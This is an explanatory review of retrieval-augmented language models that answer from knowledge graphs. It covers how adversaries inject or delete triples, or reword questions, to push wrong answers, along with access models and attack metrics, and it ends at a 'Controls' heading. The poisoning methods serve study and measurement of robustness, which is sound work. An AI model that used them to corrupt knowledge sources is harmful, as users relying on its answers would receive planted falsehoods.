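# How adversarial edits to a knowledge graph affect the answers of retrieval-augmented language models

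## How a language model answers questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things. A well-known public example is Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. In knowledge-graph retrieval-augmented generation (KG-RAG), a search component looks up facts in the graph that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use KG-RAG because what a model learned in training is incomplete and goes out of date, and because a model that relies on its training alone sometimes makes facts up. However, the answer then depends on the graph, and outsiders can edit some graphs.

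### Facts, paths and a toy graph

A knowledge graph records facts about entities, such as films, towns, people and countries. Each fact is a triple, which consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A relation is a type of link, such as "directed by". The order of the entities matters: in a triple stating that a town lies in a country, the town is the head and the country is the tail. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples built from them.

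Here is a graph of five triples, all of them invented:

- (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Halmer)
- (Halmer, located_in, Vestria)
- (The Grey Ferry, directed_by, Ida Moren)
- (Ida Moren, born_in, Port Essel)
- (Port Essel, located_in, Corvia)

*The Grey Ferry* is a film shot in Halmer, a town in the country of Vestria. The other three triples are about the film's director, who comes from a port in Corvia, a different country.

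Suppose someone asks: "In which country did the crew shoot *The Grey Ferry*?" No single triple holds the answer. The question does name one entity, the film, and the search can start there. Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, call an entity that the question directly involves a topic entity. Finding it in the graph is a task of its own, entity linking, and usually comes first. From the topic entity the answer is two steps, or hops, away:

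1. Start at The Grey Ferry and follow filmed_in. This leads to Halmer.
2. Start at Halmer and follow located_in. This leads to Vestria.

The sequence (filmed_in, located_in) is a relation path. It doesn't specify the entities along the way, so the same path would lead from any other film in the graph to the country where it was filmed. Grounding a relation path means finding the chains of triples that fit it, starting from the topic entity. Only one chain fits in the toy graph, but several may fit in a real one. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question asking for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The path runs from the series to the winning team and then to its stadium. It can be grounded in two ways, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, so the system still has to choose between them.

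The choice of path also matters. The path (directed_by, born_in, located_in) also starts at The Grey Ferry, can be grounded in the graph, and ends at Corvia. Every triple on it is true, but the path answers a different question, which is where the director was born.

### Two functions

Zhao and colleagues write the whole pipeline as two functions, one after the other:

evidence = Retriever(question, graph)

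answer = Generator(question, evidence)

The retriever selects triples or paths from the graph, and the generator, which is the language model, turns them into an answer. For the toy question, a good retriever returns the first two triples. The generator receives them as text together with the question and writes "Vestria". If the retriever had returned the director's three triples instead, the generator's input would have mentioned Corvia but not Vestria. A wrong answer can therefore come from either the retriever or the generator, and the only way to tell which is to examine the evidence passed between them.

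There is a complication. The generator also has parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it learned in training and can recall without any retrieval. On WebQSP, a common set of test questions, Luo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave a correct first answer to 64.4% of questions with no graph at all. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a system used the graph, and for a famous film the model may know the country anyway. (For an invented film it cannot, which is one reason to reason with a toy graph.)

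Much of the research on edited graphs uses four KG-RAG systems, which Zhao and colleagues sort by the shape of the data each system retrieves. RoG and GCR retrieve paths, while G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG retrieve subgraphs, which are small pieces of the graph that need not form a line.

### Systems that retrieve paths

RoG, the system in *Reasoning on Graphs*, uses a single language model both to write relation paths that could lead to an answer and to answer the question from the results of following those paths. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for both tasks on training questions. The training targets for the first task were the shortest paths in the graph between the entities in a question and its known answers.

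When a new question arrives, the model writes three relation paths, which serve as plans. A breadth-first search then grounds each plan. It starts at the topic entity, at every step follows only those triples whose relation comes next in the plan, and keeps each chain that reaches the plan's full length. All the chains go back to the model as text, and the model writes the answer. In symbols, with q for the question, G for the graph, z for a relation path and a for the answer:

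P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q), summed over the relation paths z

The last factor does not contain G. The model plans from the question alone, using what it learned about the graph's relations in training. Adding or removing a triple after training therefore does not change the plans, only the entities they can lead to.

Luo and colleagues also tested RoG with parts removed or replaced. On WebQSP, treating every entity at the end of a retrieved path as an answer found 79.9% of the correct answers, but only 46.9% of the returned answers were correct. When the model chose among the paths, it found 75.8% of the correct answers, and 74.8% of its answers were correct. The system's F1 score, which balances those two quantities, was 49.7 with no retrieved paths and 35.2 with paths chosen at random from the graph, so irrelevant evidence was worse than none even though nobody had falsified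 it.

A language model that writes paths freely can write ones that do not exist in the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, GCR, that prevents this. GCR first collects every path of up to two hops from the question's entities, turns the paths into text, and stores them in a prefix tree, where texts with the same beginning share a branch. A fine-tuned Llama model of 8 billion parameters then writes a path piece by piece, and the tree allows only pieces that continue a stored path. In the toy graph, once the model has written "The Grey Ferry, filmed_in", the only entity it can write next is Halmer. Corvia is three hops from the film, so it is not in the tree.

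The model produces ten such paths in parallel and then, without the constraint, generates a tentative answer for each. A second, general-purpose model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini in the original experiments) uses the paths and tentative answers to produce the final answer. The fine-tuned model and its tree are the retriever, and the general-purpose model is the generator. When Luo and colleagues removed the second model, the share of returned answers that were correct fell from 80.0% to 58.0% on WebQSP.

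Luo and colleagues describe GCR as having "zero reasoning hallucination", which is true in a narrow sense. With the constraint, every correct answer they checked came with a path that exists in the graph. Without it, that share fell to 48.1% on ComplexWebQuestions, a harder test set, while the share of correct answers barely changed. But the constraint guarantees only that paths match the graph, and this guarantee rests on the premise that facts in knowledge graphs have usually been verified. A false triple within two hops of the topic entity goes into the tree just as a true one does.

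### Systems that retrieve subgraphs

G-Retriever does not plan paths. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, convert the text of each entity and each relation link into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and do the same with the question. The entities and links closest to the question receive prizes, with the largest prize for the closest match. The system then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest value of

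total prizes − (number of links × cost per link)

This is the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. In the toy question, ignoring prizes for links, suppose that The Grey Ferry gets a prize of 3, Vestria 2 and Corvia 1, and that each link subtracts 0.5 from the score (the value He and colleagues used for WebQSP). The Grey Ferry, Halmer and Vestria, joined by two links, score 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4. Halmer has no prize because its name has nothing in common with the question, but it is included because it connects the other two. Reaching Corvia would take three more links, which would subtract 1.5 and add only 1, so Corvia is left out. On WebQSP, retrieval cut the average graph from 1,371 entities to 18.

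The language model then receives the subgraph in two forms. One is plain text that lists the entities and links. The other is a soft prompt, a single vector that the system places before the text as though it were an extra word. A graph neural network, which computes a representation from entities and their neighbours, compresses the subgraph into this vector. The language model's weights stay fixed while the graph neural network is trained. Some accounts of G-Retriever mention only the soft prompt. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, describe the vector as the model's view of the graph.

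The graph encoder's vector turns out to matter less than the text. He et al. had found that accuracy on WebQSP fell from about 70% to 55% without the graph encoder and to 57% without the text, and concluded that the two forms complement each other. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, found that the vectors were almost identical from one question to the next. A fixed vector trained without a graph did as well as the real ones (71.3% against 70.3%), while removing the text lowered accuracy by 29 points. When they recomputed the vector from a corrupted graph and left the text unchanged, accuracy moved by less than two points, which is within the threshold they set for noise. The vector seems to help the model identify the type of task, while the graph's content reaches the model as text. An edit to the graph should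 therefore affect G-Retriever's answers mainly through the text.

SubgraphRAG, a system by Li and colleagues, scores each candidate triple separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, 100 by default, even if they are not connected to one another. A small neural network computes each score from embeddings of the question, the head, the relation and the tail, plus a code for the triple's distance from the topic entity.

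The distance code records numbers that spread through the graph in rounds. The topic entity starts with 1 and all other entities with 0. In each round, every entity takes the average of the numbers at the heads of the triples that point to it. In the toy graph, a nonzero number first reaches Halmer and Ida Moren after one round, Vestria and Port Essel after two, and Corvia after three. A second run follows the triples in reverse. The numbers from all rounds give the network information about each entity's position relative to the film, which the text of a triple does not contain. For example, (Port Essel, located_in, Corvia) and (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) look similar until one knows how each connects to the question.

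Li and colleagues trained SubgraphRAG's retrieval network to pick out triples on the shortest paths between topic entities and answers, a training signal similar to RoG's. An ordinary language model, without fine-tuning, then receives the 100 retrieved triples as a list and must use them to explain its answer. On WebQSP, SubgraphRAG's evidence contained on average 94% of a question's correct answers, against 81% for RoG and 55% for G-Retriever. SubgraphRAG retrieved more evidence than the other two, but Li and colleagues found that it kept its lead when it retrieved less.

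### Curated graphs and extracted graphs

All four systems ran on Freebase, a collaboratively built graph. Luo and colleagues report in the RoG paper that it has around 88 million entities, 20,000 relations and 126 million triples. In curated graphs such as Freebase and Wikidata, people or imports from other databases supply the facts, each entity has one entry, and relations come from a fixed vocabulary. Experiments rarely search all of Freebase. In the versions of the test sets that Zhao and colleagues used, each question comes with an extract of the graph around its topic entities, averaging about 4,200 triples.

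Many organisations have documents but no knowledge graph. A language model can build one from the documents. Microsoft's GraphRAG has a model read a collection piece by piece and list the entities and relationships it finds, each with a short description. The software groups closely linked entities into communities, and the model summarises each one. For a question about the whole collection, the model drafts partial answers from these summaries and merges them. For a question about one entity, the software gathers that entity, its neighbours and the related text.

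LightRAG, an open-source system, also extracts entities and relations automatically but pairs the graph with ordinary text search. For each question, it retrieves passages whose embeddings resemble the question's, and separately uses keywords to retrieve entities and relations. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) explains that the descriptions written during extraction go into the prompt along with the passages, and that these descriptions don't record which document they came from.

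Entities are named less consistently in an extracted graph than in a curated one. If one document uses "Halmer" and another "Halmer-on-Sea", extraction may create two entities for the same place. The film would then link to one and Vestria to the other, so the path (filmed_in, located_in) would no longer connect the film to Vestria, even though both facts are in the graph. Inconsistent names also make it harder to link entities in the question to the graph. For one method, *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) skipped entity linking and compared the question with every triple, because an entity in the question was not guaranteed to have an exact counterpart in the extracted graph. Findings from RoG or GCR, which start their search at a known topic entity, may therefore not apply to GraphRAG or LightRAG.

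### The two test sets

Most of the published numbers come from two sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). WebQSP has 1,628 test questions, about two thirds of them answerable in one hop and the rest in two. CWQ has 3,531, derived from WebQSP by extending and combining the underlying database queries, and some of these need up to four hops. The share that needs three or more is unclear. Luo and colleagues put it at 20.8% in the RoG paper, while Li and colleagues put it at 6.1%. Nearly half of the WebQSP questions and about 30% of those in CWQ have more than one correct answer, so a system can be partly right.

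WebQSP and CWQ both have serious flaws. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, point out that Freebase closed in 2016, so some of the listed answers are out of date and may contradict what a newer model has learned. They add that recent models have probably seen the questions in training. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual check that found only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers correct, and 49% of 300 from CWQ. According to Li and colleagues, more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, also appear among the CWQ training questions. RoG was trained on both sets together, and when Li and colleagues retrained it on each one separately, the share of WebQSP questions with at least one correct answer fell from 86.7% to 82.2%. Comparing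 one system with and without an edit to its graph avoids some of these problems, because both runs use the same faulty questions, so such comparisons are more reliable than the absolute scores.

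## What an attacker can see and change

An attacker who can read the whole graph and knows which triples lead to the correct answer can use that knowledge to choose a single edit, while one who knows only the question has to guess. Researchers call these levels of knowledge black-box, gray-box and white-box, but a single label fits a KG-RAG system badly because the same attacker may know everything about one component and nothing about another. An attacker may also know about a component without being able to change it.

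### Access to each component

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, defines black-box, white-box and gray-box access separately for each component. An attacker with black-box access to a component can only give it inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the parameters, architecture and source code. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as also seeing the probability a language model assigns to each word it writes.

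For a system that answers from a knowledge graph, six things need checking:

- The graph. With black-box access, the attacker learns about it only through the system's answers. With white-box access, the attacker can read every triple. In between, the attacker might have part of the graph.
- The retriever. Black-box access means submitting questions and seeing which evidence comes back. White-box access lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how a small change to the question would change the ranking of the results.
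- The generator. A black-box attacker sees only its answers.
- The prompts, meaning the instructions that the system sends to the language model along with the evidence. The attacker may or may not know their wording.
- The questions. The attacker may know the exact question, have a sample of similar ones, or have neither.
- The correct answers. These matter most for deletion, since it is hard to find the triples that support an answer without knowing the answer.

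By this standard, an attacker who can see and edit the graph but not the parameters of the retriever or the generator has gray-box access to the system. The attacker has roughly this access in several of the main studies, though the name for it varies.

Rating an attacker's knowledge component by component predates most research on KG-RAG. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) rated knowledge of the graph, the model and the queries as full, partial or absent. They studied systems that answer logical queries by comparing embeddings, without a language model. The attacker they assumed had part of the graph and knew what type of embedding the system used, but did not have the trained model.

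Other studies differ in both their targets and their attackers. Zhao and colleagues attack RoG, GCR, G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system that translates a question into a formal database query and returns the result, so no generator reads any evidence. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026) both work with extracted graphs. The attacker in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) can only add documents to the collection from which such a graph is extracted, and the attacker in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) can only reword the question.

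| Study and its own label | Graph | Retriever | Generator and prompts | Questions and correct answers | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: black-box | Reads all of it | No access | No access | Knows the question, not the answer | Adds a few triples per question |
| Pokharel and colleagues: black-box | Reads all of it | Can submit questions | No separate generator | Knows the question and finds the answer by running the query | Removes a few triples from the stored graph |
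| Tang and colleagues, top tier: white-box | Reads the evidence graph for one question | Has gradients | No access needed | Knows the question | Rewords the question and removes 5% of its evidence graph |
| Park and colleagues: gray-box | Queries it through a database interface | No control of parameters | No control of parameters | Has a sample of typical questions | Alters summaries, links and scores in the stored graph |
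| Xi and colleagues: rated by component | Has a part of it | Knows the type of embedding | No generator | Does not see users' queries | Adds a limited number of facts, or plants misleading clues for the person asking |
| *GraphRAG under Fire*: black-box | No access | No access | No access | Knows the questions | Adds documents |
| Kumar and Mishra: black-box | No access needed | No access to internals | Sees answers | Knows the question | Rewords the question |

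### One label, several meanings

In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the attacker can inspect and modify the graph, which is white-box access to that component. The attacker has less than black-box access to the retriever and generator, since the attacker never observes the system's output. The attack as a whole is therefore gray-box, although Zhao and colleagues call the setting fully black-box.

However, the attack writes relation paths for its false facts using the fine-tuned model from RoG, one of the four systems under attack. Zhao and colleagues argue that using a target's language model in this way respects the black-box setting, because the attacker never interacts with the deployed copy. But RoG's retriever plans with the same model, so an attacker targeting RoG has considerable knowledge of its retriever.

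Research on text-based retrieval has the same problem. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), an attacker with "black-box knowledge" knows the type of retriever, the preprocessing steps and the family of the language model. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses none of this information, but the paper does not call the attack knowledge-free, because the attacker knows the target questions and uses a separate language model to write and check the false documents.

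Park and colleagues call an attacker "gray-box" if the attacker has a representative set of questions and can query the graph through a standard database interface. They have in mind companies whose analysts keep asking similar questions. Beyond this gray-box access, their results assume that the attacker knows beforehand which kind of edit to choose. They tested three kinds of edit and reported the most successful one for each combination of system and dataset. For HippoRAG2, a graph-based retrieval system, this was adding false links on one dataset and altering stored scores on the other.

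Tang and colleagues describe three cumulative tiers of access. In the first, the attacker sees how the retriever ranks passages and rewords the question to push the relevant ones down. In the second, the attacker also has the retriever's gradients, which make the rewording more precise. In the third, the attacker can also delete triples, but has already reworded the question. Deleting a triple does not require gradients, so the third tier does not represent an attacker who has access only to the graph. Tang and colleagues tested that case separately, but on only one dataset.

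### Powers to edit and their limits

If G is the original graph, A the set of injected triples and D the set of deleted ones, then

edited graph = (G without D) + A

An edit budget is a limit on the size of A, D or both. Zhao and colleagues allow only injection, so D is empty, while Pokharel and colleagues allow only deletion, so A is empty. In the toy graph, an attacker who can only inject might add (Halmer, located_in, Corvia), but (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) would still be there, and the retriever could return both. An attacker who can also delete could remove the original triple and leave Corvia as the only country on the path. None of the attackers in the table can both add and remove triples in the stored graph.

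Many threat models also forbid attackers from adding new entities and relations. Zhao and colleagues impose this rule because unfamiliar names are easier to detect. The rule on relations also matches how some graphs work. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Data administrators* page lists creating new relations among that group's special rights. Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker for Wikipedia and its sister projects, contains a proposal to bar new and anonymous users from editing Wikidata's relation definitions.

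The rule still leaves the attacker many possible edits. The toy graph has six entities and four relations, which allow 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 triples. Five are already in the graph, so there are 139 possible injections, many of them absurd, and only five possible deletions.

The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. An edit to the stored graph persists and can affect other questions. Removing (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) would damage the answer to every question that depends on the town's location, so Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether answers to other questions changed. Tang and colleagues leave the stored graph alone and instead cut triples from the evidence graph, which the system assembles for one question. They prefer to cut triples that link the central entities of different documents.

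Attack budgets are hard to compare across studies because the units differ. Zhao and colleagues set a maximum number of triples per question. Pokharel and colleagues describe their budget as a percentage in one place and as a number of triples in another. Tang and colleagues remove 5% of the evidence graph, rounded down, so a graph with fewer than 20 triples loses nothing and one with 40 loses two. The same 5% would be 210 triples in each of the 4,200-triple extracts that Zhao and colleagues used.

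Percentages can also make an attack look smaller than it is. Park and colleagues emphasise that they changed as little as 0.016% of the structures they targeted, a figure from HippoRAG2, where they changed 49 of 311,419. On the same dataset, their attack on Microsoft's GraphRAG changed 450 of 9,328, or 4.8%. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from how many of these structures each system stores.

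### Routes to a real graph

Kumar and Mishra call write access to a graph or document collection a strong and often unrealistic assumption. That is probably fair for a company's private database, but less convincing for Wikidata, where people have repeatedly planted false information that then spread to other products.

In 2017, iPhone users who asked for the national anthem of Bulgaria were told it was "Despacito", a pop song. The cause was vandalism of the country's Wikidata entry (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*). The following year, Apple's assistant Siri wrongly told a user that the comics writer Stan Lee had died. Gizmodo traced the error to a Wikidata user who had added a date of death. An editor also reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that vandalism had replaced the name "Russia" in thousands of Russian Wikipedia articles. Someone reverted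 the change within an hour, but many readers still saw it because the articles were slow to update. A KG-RAG system that works from an occasional copy of Wikidata could keep a false fact for much longer.

These cases look like pranks, and none involved a language model answering from retrieved triples. But they show that false statements in an open graph can reach people through a product that relies on it. The evidence for organised manipulation is weaker. Pokharel and colleagues state that coordinated misinformation campaigns have targeted Wikidata, but their source is a list of political editing incidents on Wikipedia.

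Wikidata's editors look for vandalism, but they have a lot to check. The site receives about ten edits a second, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues, and vandalism of text in languages other than English lasts more than twice as long as vandalism in English. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, editors also agreed to bar anonymous and very new accounts from changing any entry that at least 500 Wikimedia pages use. Those accounts can still change less-used entries, and the answer to a multi-hop question may well depend on one. If the toy graph were part of Wikidata, Vestria might be protected by this rule while Halmer was not.

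Other graphs take in outside information without letting outsiders edit them directly. Xi and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where graphs have to absorb new threat reports quickly, including some that are false. Medical graphs rely more on curated sources, but their growing size pushes maintainers towards third-party datasets. Some AI agents also store what they learn from conversations as a graph. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes an attacker who has no permission to edit such a graph or add documents to a collection, but who gets false relations into the graph through the agent's ordinary process of saving memories.

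Two threat models give the attacker internal access. Park and colleagues assume an employee who can write to the database, or an outsider who has compromised its interface. They note that typical systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, with no separate integrity checks. Tang and colleagues assume an insider or a compromised component that handles the evidence for each question. Both situations are possible, but neither group cites an incident to support its threat model. Someone who controls the evidence on its way to the generator could presumably do much worse than delete 5% of it, so the 5% limit is a choice of experimental design.

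False triples also appear without any attacker. *Less is More* (2025) attributes errors in extracted graphs to mistakes in the source documents and to the extraction process. Zhao and colleagues use such errors to argue that even internally curated graphs are exposed. This is a reason to test systems on faulty graphs, but accidental errors don't represent an attack well because nobody chooses where they fall. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) compared errors within two hops of a question's entities with errors spread across the question's whole graph. Most systems' performance declined more gradually when the errors were spread out, because fewer of them touched the reasoning path, where an attacker would put them.

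### Why deletion usually takes more privilege

Zhao and colleagues rule out deletion partly on the grounds that many graphs, Wikidata among them, require additional permissions for it. For individual facts on Wikidata, this seems to be wrong. In the edits that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected, anonymous users made 14% of those that removed content and 7% of those that added it. (Content here includes names and descriptions as well as triples.)

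Removals seem to attract more scrutiny than additions. Editors reverted 35% of removals and 11% of additions. The dataset deliberately over-represents reverted edits, so only the comparison between the two figures is informative. The reverted edits also include honest mistakes, so the gap does not show that malicious removals are more likely to be caught than malicious additions.

The claim is more plausible for graphs that are not openly editable, because outsiders mostly reach them through channels that only add information. A person can publish a web page, file a threat report or tell an agent something false, but none of these actions removes a fact that came from someone else. Tran and colleagues accordingly treat an attacker who can insert documents, but not read or delete them, as the realistic case for a document collection. Even taking down one document might achieve little if others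 repeat the same fact. Removing a triple from the stored graph generally requires write access to the database. Pokharel and colleagues, for example, sent a delete command to the database's update interface.

Deletion also tends to require more knowledge than injection, which can start from any plausible wrong answer. The deletion attack by Pokharel and colleagues first runs the query to get the correct answer, then looks for triples that contain that answer and use a relation from the query. In the toy question, an attacker who wants to delete the right triple must first learn that the crew filmed in Halmer or that Halmer is in Vestria, while one who injects a triple can start by guessing that Corvia would sound believable.

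## How robustness to graph edits is measured

An edit to a knowledge graph can stop a system from giving the correct answer, make it give the wrong answer the attacker chose (the target), or do both. Suppose someone adds (Halmer, located_in, Corvia) to the toy graph and then asks where the crew shot *The Grey Ferry*. The reply "Vestria and Corvia" contains both the correct answer, Vestria, and the target, Corvia, while "I don't know" contains neither. Researchers therefore use two families of measures, one for each effect.

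### Correct answers lost, target answers given

For one question, let C be the set of correct answers, T the set of target answers, and P the list of answers the system gives, best first. The symbol ∩ stands for overlap, and |P| for the number of answers in P. Zhao and colleagues measure the loss of correct answers with six standard scores:

- Hit = 1 if P contains at least one correct answer, otherwise 0
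- Precision = |P ∩ C| / |P|, the share of the given answers that are correct
- Recall = |P ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the correct answers that the system gives
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Hits@1 = 1 if the first answer in P is correct, otherwise 0
- Exact match = 1 if P and C contain exactly the same answers, otherwise 0

Researchers average each score over the test questions, once with the clean graph and once with the edited one, and report the fall. The other family covers the production of target answers:

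- Attack success rate = the share of attacked questions for which P contains a target answer
- A-Precision = the average of |P ∩ T| / |P|
- A-H@1 = the share of attacked questions for which the first answer in P is a target
- A-MRR = the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the highest-placed target in P (a question with no target in P contributes 0)

The "A" stands for "attack-oriented", and MRR stands for "mean reciprocal rank". Zhao and colleagues introduced the last three because a success rate does not show what proportion of the answers in a list are targets.

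One of their own cases shows how far these scores can diverge. The question was which languages people speak in the place that appointed the politician Michelle Bachelet to a government post, and the test set lists five correct answers. With the clean graph, RoG gave one of them, Spanish. After the injection it gave Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order, and the first three were targets. The scores for this question work out as follows:

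| Score | Clean graph | Edited graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hits@1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a target answer | 0 | 1 |
| A-Precision | 0 | 0.75 |
| A-H@1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/r, the term averaged in A-MRR | 0 | 1 |

Hit, recall and exact match do not change, even though three quarters of the list is now false and a false answer comes first. Exact match was already zero, so it could not fall.

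Papers can also use the same metric name for different calculations. Kumar and Mishra count an exact match whenever the correct entity's identifier appears anywhere in the output, which is closer to Hit. In He's LightRAG experiments, an exact match requires the whole answer to be identical to the reference text. None of 4,647 answers matched, so the main score in those experiments is based on whether the answer contains specific required values.

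Definitions of attack success differ too. He counts a success only if the answer contains the attacker's value, contains none of the required correct values and is not a refusal. Disruption, a separate measure, is the share of answers with no correct value, whatever replaced it. With five poisoned passages per question, disruption was 60% to 62% and attack success was 22% to 27%, so the success rate left out more than half of the disrupted answers.

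A strict definition can also miss attacks that work. He planted fake amendments to building regulations, and all 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule. The strict success rate was still zero because the answers also mentioned the true value, describing it as superseded. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of edited documents, likewise leaves out answers that match both the correct value and the planted one.

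### Following the attack through retrieval and generation

Neither family shows where in the system an attack took hold. Zhao and colleagues add two stage measures for that:

attack retrieved ratio = questions whose evidence contains injected triples leading to a target / all attacked questions

attack generated ratio = questions in that contaminated group for which the generator gives a target / questions in that group

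In a hypothetical attack on 100 questions, injected triples appear in the retrieved evidence for 90, and the generator gives the target answer for 45 of those 90. The attack retrieved ratio is 90/100 = 0.9, the attack generated ratio is 45/90 = 0.5, and the attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The product equals the success rate only if the system never gives a target answer when its evidence is free of injected triples. It might still give one, because attackers choose plausible wrong answers and a language model can make a plausible mistake on its own. If two of the other ten questions also received the target answer, the success rate would be 0.47 while the product stayed at 0.45. Counting target answers on the clean graph shows how many the system gives without any attack.

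Each of the 45 target answers required the retriever to pass on the false triples and the generator to accept them. Halving either the retrieval ratio (0.9) or the generation ratio (0.5) would cut the success rate to 0.225, so neither stage accounts for more of the 45 answers than the other. The higher retrieval ratio therefore doesn't show that retrieval is the weaker stage. Zhao and colleagues come close to reading such ratios that way when they call retrieval the primary vulnerability because injected triples reached the evidence for over 90% of questions.

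The two ratios also describe different groups of questions. The generated ratio covers only questions whose evidence is contaminated, so a stricter retriever that let through only the most convincing false triples could raise it without any change to the generator. The retrieved ratio depends on how much evidence a system collects. A retriever that returns 100 triples has more chances to include a false one than a retriever that returns a few paths, even if the first retriever ranks triples better.

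Both ratios omit much of the damage. In the invented case, the generator did not give the target answer on 45 contaminated questions, but it may have refused some of them or given a different wrong answer. Some of the target answers it did give may have replaced answers that were already wrong. The ratios also record only whether the evidence contains false triples, not whether it lacks true ones.

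Research on text retrieval shows why missing evidence matters. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents in a scientific collection and examined the top ten results for 300 queries. With their combined keyword and semantic search, one planted document per query contaminated the results of every query, so a retrieved ratio would have stayed at 1 however many more were planted. But the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the results fell from 65% with one planted document to 55% with five.

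This crowding-out doesn't always happen. When He raised the number of poisoned passages per question from one to five, the number of clean references cited in each answer also rose, from about 3.5 to 7. The poisoned passages were added to the correct evidence without displacing it, so the attack's greater success had some other cause.

Disruptions at different points can also reinforce each other. Tang and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well a system retrieved the facts that support an answer. Mildly rewording the question lowered the score by 0.004, and cutting triples lowered it by 0.013, but doing both lowered it by 0.070. They explain this by saying that the graph helps the system recover from a poor initial search, and that cutting triples removes this help. If they are right, there is no natural way to divide the 0.070 drop between the two changes.

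### A replay test for injected triples

An extra run can separate the answers a system loses because true evidence was crowded out from those it loses because the generator believed false evidence. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers. An experimenter puts the same 100 questions to the same system under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the system searches the unedited graph. It answers 80 questions correctly.
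2. In the stripped run, the system searches the edited graph, but the experimenter removes every injected triple from the evidence before the generator sees it. It answers 72 correctly.
3. In the full run, the system searches the edited graph and the generator receives everything the retriever found. It answers 50 correctly.

The generator receives no false triples in either the clean run or the stripped run, so the gap of 8 comes from losing useful true triples that the injected ones displaced. The true evidence is identical in the stripped and full runs, so the gap of 22 comes from the false triples. They led the generator either to answer as they state or to make some other mistake, and counting the target answers helps to tell these apart.

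The experimenter must leave the slots of removed triples empty, because filling them with the next-best triples would bring back the evidence that had been crowded out. In path-based systems, removing a false step leaves a fragment of the path, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether to keep it. In the toy graph, for example, removing (Halmer, located_in, Corvia) leaves only the part of the false path that links the film and Halmer.

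The two gaps matter for choosing a defence. Even a perfect filter between the retriever and the generator could only raise the score from 50 to 72, the score of the stripped run. Another system might score 80, 52 and 50. Its total loss would be the same, and its two stage ratios could be too, but a perfect filter would recover only two answers, so its developers would need to keep the false triples out of the search.

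Zhao and colleagues report runs that correspond to the clean and full runs, but no stripped run. The closest published design is a three-condition comparison by Kumar and Mishra, who reworded questions rather than editing the graph.

### The equivalent test for deletion

A deletion leaves no false triples to strip out, so the experimenter can instead remove the deleted triples from the clean run's evidence and give the generator the rest without a new search. Comparing this "cut run" with the clean run shows how much losing the fact itself harms the answers. Another run, in which the system searches the edited graph, shows how the retriever responds to the loss.

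Suppose (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) is the deleted triple. In the cut run, the generator's input includes the fact that the crew filmed in Halmer but not where Halmer is. In a new search, the retriever might find another route to Vestria, if the graph has one, which would make accuracy higher than in the cut run. It might also return the director's path to Corvia, which could make accuracy lower.

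Outside the study of attacks, researchers have used similar interventions on evidence. *CUE-R* (2026) removes, replaces or duplicates one piece of evidence and measures the effect on correctness, grounding and confidence. For systems that search in several steps, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a step's results and reruns the system from that point. It reuses the record of everything earlier, so that later differences trace back to the deletion.

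A deletion test also needs a run with no graph, because the model may already know the answers. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from parametric knowledge and 62 after the deletion, the damaged graph is contributing very little, even if 62 looks like a robust result. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a no-graph baseline and two levels of deletion, labelled 20% and 40%, which remove critical triples at random.

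### Controls

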